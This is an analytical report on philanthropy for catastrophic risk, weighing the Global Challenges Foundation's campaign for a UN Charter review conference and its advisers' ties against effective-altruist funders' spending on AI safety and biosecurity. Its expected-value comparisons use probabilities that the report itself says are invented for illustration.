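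The Charter promised only that, if no conference had taken place by the Assembly's tenth annual session, the question of holding one would go on the agenda. At that session, the votes of a simple majority of the Assembly and seven Security Council members would be enough to call one. The Assembly took up the question in November 1955 and decided to hold a conference "at an appropriate time". The Security Council agreed the next month, although the Soviet Union voted against. Governments have never set a date, so the complaint of a broken promise has some basis, but they did consider the matter, as the Charter had promised.

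### Whether to open the Charter

Ryan concedes that the prospect of amending the Charter is bleak, and he thinks some advocates give too little attention to the ratification rule. But he argues that the alternative, an ordinary amendment under Article 108, faces the same obstacle because it also requires all five permanent members to ratify. Talks on the Security Council have gone on since 2009 without agreement on a package.

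Like the prize winners, Ryan points out that permanent members have later accepted amendments they did not support at first. When the General Assembly voted in 1963 to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15, France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. All five permanent members had ratified the change by August 1965, apparently because decolonisation had given the new majority so much weight. But he admits that states are less willing to give up a privilege than to make room for others.

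His case therefore rests on what a conference could do without ratification. Governments could agree on how to interpret the existing text. For example, the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes on settling it peacefully, but members rarely observe this. A joint declaration by 150 states could make the rule more embarrassing to ignore. The conference could also build on a 2022 decision that requires the Assembly to hold a debate within ten working days of a veto.

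This is the most realistic argument for a conference, though it also weakens the case for holding one. The Assembly adopted the 2022 rule by an ordinary resolution, without reviewing the Charter. A conference would give such statements more weight and attention, but governments could start on them next year without one, with much less effort.

Club de Madrid's *A Bold Campaign to Confront Global Crises* (2025) warns that a conference could produce an amendment that narrows what the UN may do. Other critics fear that some governments would use it to dilute commitments on human rights and gender equality. Heba Aly, the coalition's director, replies in CIVICUS Lens' *Global Governance* (2026) that the coalition has analysed General Assembly votes and found that attempts to roll back norms on climate, gender and human rights failed to win the two thirds of votes needed to change the Charter.

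Aly is probably right about amendments, because the ratification rule that protects the veto also means that a single permanent member could block a harmful change to any other part of the Charter. Past votes give less reassurance against a bargain in which a government might accept weaker language on rights in return for a seat on the Security Council. Ryan also points out that the thresholds would not prevent a conference from issuing regressive declarations. He wants the resolution that calls the conference to limit the conference's scope and to begin by reaffirming the Charter's purposes and principles.

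The timing is also difficult. *From Reform to Reinvention* (Ryan 2026), written in April 2026, reports that unpaid contributions to the UN's regular budget had reached a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025. The United States owed more than 95 per cent of the outstanding dues. It had announced its withdrawal from 66 international organisations and set up a rival "Board of Peace" with its own president as indefinite chairman. The UN's 2026 budget cut about 2,900 posts, nearly a fifth of the total.

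Aly sees this as a reason to act, because a new order will emerge anyway and either the great powers or all states will shape it. One could equally conclude that a government that is leaving UN bodies and withholding its dues will not ratify a stronger Charter, and that the UN's remaining supporters should first keep it solvent. Ryan himself argued in April that the UN could reinvent itself without a new Charter.

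Bellion-Jourdan (2026), in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*, answers the objection that rivalry between the powers makes a review impossible by arguing that better-designed negotiations could open a realistic path to a conference. Good design might well help states find compromises they would otherwise miss, but it can't create a compromise on the veto if Russia or the United States prefers no deal.

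### Where the campaign stood in late 2026

Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* set the coalition a target of 100 civil society groups and six friendly states by the end of 2025, followed by a General Assembly vote in 2027 and a conference in 2030.

Government support for an Article 109 conference has grown from almost nothing to six states, fewer than 5 per cent of the 129 the campaign needs. The leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa jointly called for a conference in November 2024. Kazakhstan and The Gambia endorsed the idea in September 2025, and Romania called for it in mid-2026, according to Haner.

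Others have come close to supporting the initiative without committing themselves. Germany called it interesting. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the Charter should be reviewed. President Sadyr Zhaparov of Kyrgyzstan had told his diplomats to start thinking about amendments. In September 2026 he also proposed a reformed and larger Security Council, according to *Жапаров БУУнун Коопсуздук кеңешин реформалоону жана курамын кеңейтүүнү сунуштады* (2026), a report by the Kyrgyz state news agency, Kabar. Haner also cites 148 countries that called for UN reform at the 2025 session. But governments have called for reform for decades, and most of them mean a larger Security Council or a smaller budget.

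Some of the endorsements are less independent than they look. Article 109 Coalition's *Former world leaders call for invoking Article 109 in Madrid* (2026) reports that a policy brief from the Club de Madrid, a forum of more than 100 former heads of state and government, recommended a conference. The Club is a member of the coalition. The foundation lists as collaborators the Global Governance Forum and Democracy Without Borders, which also campaign for a new Charter, and the Stimson Center, whose network issued Bellion-Jourdan's brief. A diplomat who hears the same idea from four organisations may not realise that they share a backer.

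A vote in 2027 looks very ambitious, because the coalition would have to win over more than 120 further governments in about a year, and the new Secretary-General, who takes office in January, may have other priorities. But the campaign has got presidents and prime ministers to discuss Charter review in public, which neither the New Shape Prize nor the drafts that followed it had done on their own. It is impossible to judge how much of this is due to the foundation, since the leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa spoke up ten months before the coalition's official launch.

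### Advisers, authors and grantees

Several people hold a role at the foundation, or write for it, while also working for a body it supports.

| Person | Tie to the foundation | Role in a body it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Johan Rockström | Adviser; co-wrote an essay in the 2026 report | Co-chairs the Earth Commission; co-chaired the Climate Governance Commission |
| Fatima Denton | Co-wrote the same essay | Co-chairs the Earth Commission |
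| David Obura | Adviser; wrote an essay in the 2026 report | Member of the Earth Commission |
| Wilfred Wan | Wrote an essay in the 2026 report | Directs SIPRI's weapons programme |
| Stefan Löfven | Contributed to the 2024 report | Chairs SIPRI's board |
| Joshua Lincoln | Adviser | Helped draft the Global Governance Forum's second UN Charter |

Four of the seven outside contributors to the 2026 report therefore came from organisations on the foundation's list. Expertise partly explains this. Few people know more about planetary limits than Rockström, and SIPRI is one of the best choices for a serious essay on nuclear risk. There is no evidence that any of the six influenced a grant to their own organisation. But much of the foundation's account of the greatest risks comes from people whose work it helps to fund, and they have little reason to tell readers that the money would do more good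 elsewhere.

The foundation discloses these ties unevenly. Its staff page mentions Obura's involvement in the Earth Commission, but Rockström's entry on the same page omits that he co-chairs it. The announcement of the 2024 grant names both men as commissioners without mentioning any connection to the foundation. The Earth Commission was more open in December 2025, when it publicised its members' essays in the foundation's report and stated in the same notice that the foundation funds it. Neither organisation published the amount. The foundation would settle most of the doubt by disclosing authors' funding in each report and barring advisers from decisions about their own projects.

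Most public assessments of these projects come from the people involved. In the grant announcement, the Earth Commission's executive director calls the foundation a "critical supporter" and the foundation's head of climate calls the commission's work impressive. The list of collaborators links to no outside evaluation. An evaluator could check whether any government had used the commission's limits in a law or budget, or whether a diplomat had changed position after meeting the Article 109 Coalition. Measuring whether a campaign had made a catastrophe less likely would be difficult. The commission's three-year grant is due to run out in 2027, and the foundation could ask for an outside evaluation before deciding whether to renew it.

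## How effective-altruist funders chose differently

Effective-altruist funders together spend hundreds of times as much as the Global Challenges Foundation on reducing catastrophic risks. They have concentrated on artificial intelligence (AI) and biosecurity (preventing and containing dangerous outbreaks), while the foundation has focused on how states make joint decisions about the climate, nature and weapons.

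### Budgets and grantees

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest of these funders. It mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund collected donations from 2017, mostly for small grants to individuals and new projects. Its managers decided in 2026 to close it.

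| | The foundation | Coefficient Giving | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | perhaps $2 million a year | AI: $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026. Biosecurity: $65 million in 2025, over $150 million so far in 2026 | $34 million in 2025, $20–40 million planned for 2026 | just under $35 million in total since 2017 |
| Main risks | climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, military AI | AI, engineered pandemics | AI (86%), biosecurity (7%) | mostly AI in recent years |
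| Technical research | some Earth-system science, share unknown | $157 million for AI in 2025, about 45% of its AI giving | roughly 23–31% | no published share |
| Policy and governance | most collaborators | no published share | roughly 29% | no published share |
| Typical grantees | campaigns, think tanks, UN bodies, scientific commissions | research institutes, training programmes, universities, think tanks | small research groups, policy groups, forecasters | individuals, new projects |

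The foundation's figure assumes that it pays out 4 per cent of its original endowment each year. The totals for AI and biosecurity come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and the sum for technical AI safety from its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The two publications may define AI work differently, so the 45 per cent is approximate.

In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes, including global health and farm animals. It has since approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That grant is about twice the dollar value of Szombatfalvy's original gift. Coefficient Giving took only 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. The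 Global Challenges Foundation's whole secretariat has seven people, while about 70 people at Coefficient Giving work on AI safety, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of who funds the field.

Tallinn's grants are easier to classify, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists them with their sums. Seventeen organisations that work mainly on policy, law or governance received almost $10 million, including $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute and $1 million for a centre at RAND, an American think tank. Technical research on AI, on detecting dangerous pathogens and on screening orders for their DNA received about $8 million, or nearly $11 million if two groups that combine research with public advocacy are included. Much of the rest went to training, forecasting and journalism. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*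 (2025), which is based on a review of the websites of all 89 recommended organisations, puts funding for catastrophic risks other than AI and biology at about $161,000, less than half of one per cent of the total.

The fund's rounds, which *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists, came to about $5 million in 2020 and $42 million in 2023.

The Long-Term Future Fund worked on a much smaller scale. It made more than 820 grants, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, or about $43,000 each on average. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its lead manager gives several reasons for closing it. Many other donors had entered AI safety since 2017, the managers thought their other work was more valuable, and some of the most promising grants, such as those for work close to policy and advocacy, were legally awkward for the charity that housed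 the fund. The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will support technical AI safety and AI governance.

### Choosing a problem before choosing a grantee

Coefficient Giving holds that a donor's most important decision is which problem to work on. In Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, it sets out three criteria:

- **Importance:** how many individuals a problem affects and how badly.
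- **Neglectedness:** how little money and attention the problem already gets.
- **Tractability:** how much progress extra money could buy.

Its example of neglect is tuberculosis. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives about 100 times as much research money, or about twelve times as much per death.

Effective altruists often multiply the three criteria together. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a co-author of the foundation's 2016 report, helped develop this version:

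good per extra dollar = (good from solving 1% more of the problem) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The three factors are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness. An extra million dollars adds 10 per cent to the resources of a field with ten million, but only 0.01 per cent to those of a field with ten billion. If the two problems were equally important and tractable, the money would do a thousand times as much good in the smaller field. In practice Coefficient Giving uses the criteria more loosely, as a guide to which causes to investigate.

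It also now gives importance significantly more weight than it did a decade ago, and tractability somewhat less, because tractability proved hard to judge. A problem that looks hopeless in the second year may be solvable by the fifth. Its example is the American campaign to allow more housing, which it funded early and which has since won major changes to the law in New York and California. This is a strong precedent for the foundation, because most people thought those rules were stuck. But a state legislature can change its housing law by majority vote, whereas any permanent member of the Security Council can block an amendment to the UN Charter.

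Within a cause, these funders try to spend each extra dollar where it does the most good. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does this formally, by asking evaluators to estimate how much good each applicant would do with each successive amount of money. Suppose an evaluator scores the first $100,000 for group A at 10 points, the second $100,000 for group A at 4, and the first $100,000 for group B at 6. With $200,000 to spend, the evaluator would give each group $100,000, because the first $100,000 for B scores higher than the second for A. Tallinn then decides how much to defer to each evaluator, and software combines their choices into a set of grants.

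### Why AI and biosecurity came first

The director of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grants argues that "transformative AI may arrive soon, and the world isn’t ready for it." Many experts now expect such systems sooner than they used to, possibly within the next few years. The director cites rapid progress in capabilities, AI systems that write software on their own, and the leading companies' fast-growing revenue. *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity* warns that "AI could lower barriers for bad actors pursuing novel biological weapons." The Survival and Flourishing Fund writes that, if humanity is careless, "AI could entirely replace the human species, and we don’t want that."

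None of these statements mentions climate change as a competing use of the money. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, examined climate change alongside asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear weapons and several other dangers when choosing its causes, but it has no dedicated climate fund. Its stated preference for "causes that receive less attention from others" probably explains much of this. ClimateWorks, an American foundation that tracks climate philanthropy, estimated that donors gave between $9.3 billion and $15.8 billion to limit climate change in 2023. The funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025, nearly three quarters of it from Coefficient Giving.

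Neglect is becoming a weaker reason to fund AI safety, however. The same funders expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, though this total counts some money twice because they fund one another. If each doubling of a field's budget produces the same amount of progress, an extra dollar now does less than a third of the good it did a year earlier. Coefficient Giving could fairly reply that better AI systems have made the problem more urgent and the research easier. It reported in March 2026 that technical AI safety was limited mainly by money and talent, and no longer by a lack of useful research approaches.

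Hardly anyone funds UN reform, so a crowded field can't explain why these funders have stayed out of it. The largest published gift to the campaign for a Charter review conference is about one million dollars. If these funders have considered the cause at all, they presumably think it has too little chance of success, would take too long, or would do too little about the risks that worry them most.

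### The extra weight on extinction

Many effective altruists, like the foundation's 2018 report, give extra weight to extinction because it would prevent all future lives. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp cite an estimate of at least ten quadrillion (10^16) future people even if humanity never leaves the Earth, and one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom of 10^58 happy simulated minds if it spreads through the universe.

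This is a strong reason for donors to fund work on AI and engineered pandemics over most of the foundation's subjects. The foundation's own 2015 table allowed for a far higher chance of an infinite impact from AI than from climate change.

But the lives at stake depend on how dangerous later centuries will be. If the chance of extinction is *r* in every century, the average number of further centuries that humanity survives is

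(1 − r) / r

The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. If the risk of extinction stayed that high per century, humanity could expect only five more centuries. At the present population and a lifespan of 75 years, that means about 53 billion lives, which is less than seven times the number of people now alive and a tiny fraction of ten quadrillion. If the risk were 0.1 per cent per century, humanity could expect 999 more centuries.

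Defenders of the larger numbers answer that the present may be unusually dangerous. Humanity might have to get through the arrival of advanced AI only once, after which the risk might fall sharply and stay low. They need not be confident of this, because even a 10 per cent chance of a future with ten quadrillion people adds a quadrillion people to the average. This is a good reply, but it also supports the foundation's case, because it is hard to see how the risk could stay very low for thousands of years without institutions to keep it there.

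Coefficient Giving's case depends only partly on the distant future, because an AI disaster within a few years would kill people alive now. The organisation divides its money among several moral outlooks, so it also pays for malaria vaccines and better conditions for hens.

### The case for institutions

Open Philanthropy's original reason for funding work on catastrophic risks was close to Szombatfalvy's diagnosis. It argued that governments and companies "may not have sufficient incentive" to deal with unlikely disasters whose harm would be widely shared. It concluded that philanthropists should step in, whereas Szombatfalvy concluded that the world needed a body that could make everyone contribute. His remedy is more fundamental, if it is achievable, because philanthropists would have to keep funding the work that governments and companies neglect.

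Technical remedies often do little until somebody requires people to use them. Tallinn's fund recommended $1.5 million in 2025 for SecureDNA, which checks orders for synthetic DNA against dangerous sequences. But a laboratory that wants to make a forbidden virus can order from a company that doesn't check, and companies that do check bear a cost that those competitors avoid. Only a rule that covers all suppliers would close the gap, and because suppliers operate in many countries, the rule would have to be international. The Montreal Protocol closed a similar gap for the gases that were destroying the ozone layer.

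AI safety could run into the same difficulty. A company in a close race would have a reason to skip a method that made its systems safer but slower or more expensive. Tallinn seems to recognise this. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists certification of data centres, speed limits, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches among his priorities. Even off-switches, which laboratories can build, need rules about who may use them.

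Institutions can also protect against more than one risk. The emergency platform that the UN Secretary-General proposed in 2023 would have helped with a pandemic, a volcanic winter, a collapse of the world's food trade or a disaster nobody has thought of, whereas a better mask protects against little besides airborne disease. A donor who compares risks one at a time will tend to undervalue a reform like this, because its benefit is spread across many risks.

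The foundation's preference for rules that many states have agreed on also addresses a problem of legitimacy that laboratory results cannot solve. If a few governments or companies decided to reflect sunlight away from the Earth, or to build a machine more intelligent than any person, they would impose the risk on billions of people who had no say. Those people would have good reason to object even if experts had judged the risk correctly, and a country that had no part in the decision would be more likely to defy it.

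Technical work nevertheless has two big advantages. A country, company or hospital can often adopt it without waiting for others. Coefficient Giving's plan against engineered pandemics relies on protective equipment, buildings that resist the spread of disease, systems that detect unfamiliar pathogens, and medicines that can be developed quickly. One country could do all of this without a treaty, and its people would be safer even if its neighbours did nothing. The pandemic agreement of 2025, by contrast, took years to negotiate and left hard questions unresolved.

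The other advantage is speed. The campaign for a Charter review hopes for a conference in 2030, and ratifying any amendment would then take years. If AI that transforms the world arrives before that process is finished, a reformed UN will come too late to govern it. The argument is much weaker for climate change and ecological decline, which will still need joint decisions in the second half of the century. The two sides therefore disagree partly about when dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who expects it within five years has good reason to support whatever can work within existing institutions, but forty years would leave time to improve them.

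### Who chooses for humanity

Cremer and Kemp take up the question of legitimacy and direct it at the study of existential risk itself. They argue that three beliefs dominate the field:

- **Transhumanism:** people should explore becoming something more than human.
- **Total utilitarianism:** the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, however many people share it.
- **Strong longtermism:** at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever will have the best effects on the distant future.

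They call this combination the techno-utopian approach. They say it appeals to important funders and mention Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy.

Cremer and Kemp's strongest example is Bostrom's early definition of existential risk, which includes a permanent failure to develop advanced technology. Under this definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable human life on Earth without major technical progress would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They suspect that most people would reject the comparison. In surveys, the underlying beliefs appear unusual even among specialists. Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers in one survey accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

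They accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but they worry that a small group acting on one might recommend measures that harm humanity, a danger they call "response risk". They want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction, and to let citizens deliberate about which futures and risks are acceptable.

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), by Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman, offers a good answer from within effective altruism, though it isn't a direct reply to Cremer and Kemp. Thornley and Shulman concede that a democracy cannot demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for the sake of the distant future. But they argue that it doesn't need to, because the cost-benefit analysis governments already use justifies far more spending on nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Suppose a programme reduced by a tenth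 of a percentage point the chance of a disaster that would kill all 340 million Americans. It would save 340,000 American lives on average. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million in such calculations, so the benefit would be about $3.4 trillion, without counting future generations or posthumans.

This largely answers the objection that concern about extinction depends on strange values, but it doesn't settle who should choose the remedies. People who agree that AI is dangerous can disagree about whether to pay for research at the companies that build it, press for a ban, or strengthen the UN. A few rich donors have great influence over which of these get money. Tallinn's fund used twelve evaluators in 2025, some recruited specifically to consider fairness or freedom. This widens the range of advice, but Tallinn decides how much to defer to each evaluator.

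The foundation is open to the same criticism. It is funded by a private fortune, its board comes mostly from finance and business, and it has no democratic mandate to redesign the UN. But its grantees' larger proposals can't take effect unless governments consent. That is a real safeguard, and much technical research lacks it because the research can change the world without anyone's consent.

### An illustrative grant of two million dollars

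The foundation probably pays out about $2 million a year. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI work in August 2026 alone. The following illustrative calculation compares two ways of spending $2 million. Every probability in it is invented.

The first grant supports a reform of global governance. If governments adopted the reform, it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe this century by one percentage point across all risks. The second grant supports technical research that has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. If the research succeeded, it would lower the chance of a catastrophe by only 0.01 percentage points, because it deals with only part of one risk. In this example, a global catastrophe kills 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity.

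lives saved on average = chance that the grant brings success × cut in the risk × deaths in the catastrophe

For the technical grant this gives

10% × 0.01% × 800 million = 8,000 lives

The result for the reform grant depends on its tractability, here the chance that two million dollars makes the difference between adoption and failure.

| Chance that the grant brings about the reform | Reform: lives saved on average | Technical research: lives saved on average | Better grant |
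|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80,000 | 8,000 | reform, by ten times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | neither |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800 | 8,000 | research, by ten times |

Major UN reforms are so rare that nobody can tell whether one has a chance of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, but a donor can at least break the question into parts. If a whole campaign would cost $40 million and had a 2 per cent chance of success, and if every dollar contributed equally, $2 million would buy a twentieth of that chance, or one in 1,000. Someone who thinks the campaign has a 0.2 per cent chance should choose the research. The research's chance of success is also uncertain. If it is 1 per cent instead of 10, the reform needs only a one in 10,000 chance to match it.

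The possibility of extinction changes the comparison more than any of these factors. Suppose the technical grant reduces a risk that would kill all eight billion people, while the reform still prevents catastrophes that kill a tenth of them. The table counts future generations as 1,000 billion lives, the number of people who would be born over 10,000 years if the population stayed at its present size.

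| What the technical grant would prevent | What the reform would prevent | Chance the reform grant needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| a tenth of humanity dying | the same | 0.1% |
| extinction, counting only people now alive | a tenth of humanity dying | 1% |
| extinction, counting future generations too | a tenth of humanity dying | over 100% |
| extinction, counting future generations too | catastrophes of which 1 in 100 would have been extinction | about 9% |

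A donor who counts future generations in full could never prefer a reform that does nothing about extinction, because its chance of success would have to exceed 100 per cent. If even one in a hundred of the catastrophes it prevented would have ended humanity, the required chance falls to 9 per cent, which is possible but still a lot to expect from two million dollars. The foundation could therefore appeal to such donors by explaining how better governance would reduce the risk of extinction. It makes little effort to do so, because it no longer treats extinction as a separate category.

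The calculation also leaves out the harm that either grant could do. A Charter conference might weaken commitments that states have already made, and research that makes AI systems more reliable might encourage companies to deploy more powerful ones sooner. If a grant is equally likely to raise or lower the risk by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however large the other numbers in the calculation are.

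### Where the two approaches overlap

Effective-altruist funders also pay for a great deal of policy work, so the contrast between governance and technology is too neat. On the rough count above, Tallinn's fund gave policy groups about as much as it gave technical researchers in 2025. In its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, Coefficient Giving invited projects on law, policy and international coordination, and it has recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

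Some of this money goes to work very close to the foundation's own. In 2025 Tallinn's fund recommended $400,000 for the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva group that works with the UN on governing new technology. That is about a fifth of what the foundation probably spends in a year. In 2026 the fund opened an experimental round of $2–4 million for work on climate change, including policy advocacy. That round could exceed the foundation's annual payouts, though it would still be a small part of Tallinn's planned giving for that year.

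Effective-altruist funders differ more clearly from the foundation in the kind of governance they support. They mostly fund work on rules for a single technology, which a national parliament, a regulator or a group of leading states could adopt. The foundation wants to improve the international institutions that states use for every subject. A majority in one legislature can pass a law that obliges AI companies to test their models, while strengthening the General Assembly requires the support of most of the world's governments, including all five permanent members of the Security Council if it involves changing the Charter.

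Besides its political work, the foundation pays natural scientists at the Earth Commission to estimate planetary limits. Ten years ago it shared authors, reviewers and a list of risks with effective-altruist funders. Its early publications included work by researchers from the Oxford circle that advised those funders. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who wrote the 2016 report with four others, now runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity work. Tallinn co-founded both the Future of Life Institute, whose staff reviewed the foundation's AI chapters in 2018, and the Cambridge centre that publicised the foundation's 2017 report.

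The foundation has since dropped pandemics and narrowed its AI work to military uses, while the other funders have focused more on AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* notes that Tallinn's fund used to give more to nuclear risk and to general preparation for disasters. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a fund that has made more than $400 million in grants. It is meant for work outside Coefficient's main AI and biosecurity programmes, but it still focuses primarily on those two areas. The Transformative AI Fund will support nuclear and biological work only where AI is involved. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, the adviser Longview Philanthropy is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, so neither of the two funds that Giving What We Can had relied on for catastrophic risks will remain.

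How much this has hurt other work is disputed. After *Historical EA funding data* (Jacco, 2025) compiled the movement's grants, a reader objected that several well-known groups concerned with many kinds of catastrophe had shrunk, including one that studies how to feed people after a nuclear winter. Jacco's figures for Open Philanthropy suggested that its giving outside AI had stayed about level and that the AI money was extra. Both can be true, because the figures left out other donors and a steady total can still go to different groups. The Global Challenges Foundation is now one of the few private donors concerned with catastrophic risk in general whose main interest is not AI.

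### What each side has said about the other

Very little of this disagreement is on record. The effective altruism movement's online forum describes the foundation in one neutral sentence, as a Swedish non-profit that promotes governance reforms to reduce catastrophic risk. A mirror of the forum lists only one item under the foundation's name, a 2017 talk that drew no comments. That list is incomplete, since the forum also has a post about the foundation's five small research grants. Still, the subject attracted little interest. Neither the foundation nor any of the three funders appears to have published criticism of the other side's priorities.

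The rest is inferred from grants, which can mislead. Coefficient Giving says it will stay out of some promising areas if it can't find the right person to lead them, and that a lack of staff time is the main thing keeping it from doing more. The Transformative AI Fund gives limited expertise as one reason for leaving most biosecurity and nuclear work to others. A funder may therefore have no programme on UN reform because nobody suitable has proposed one. Similarly, the foundation has never said that its role in AI safety is small because it considers the subject less important. It may think that two million dollars would make little difference beside a billion.
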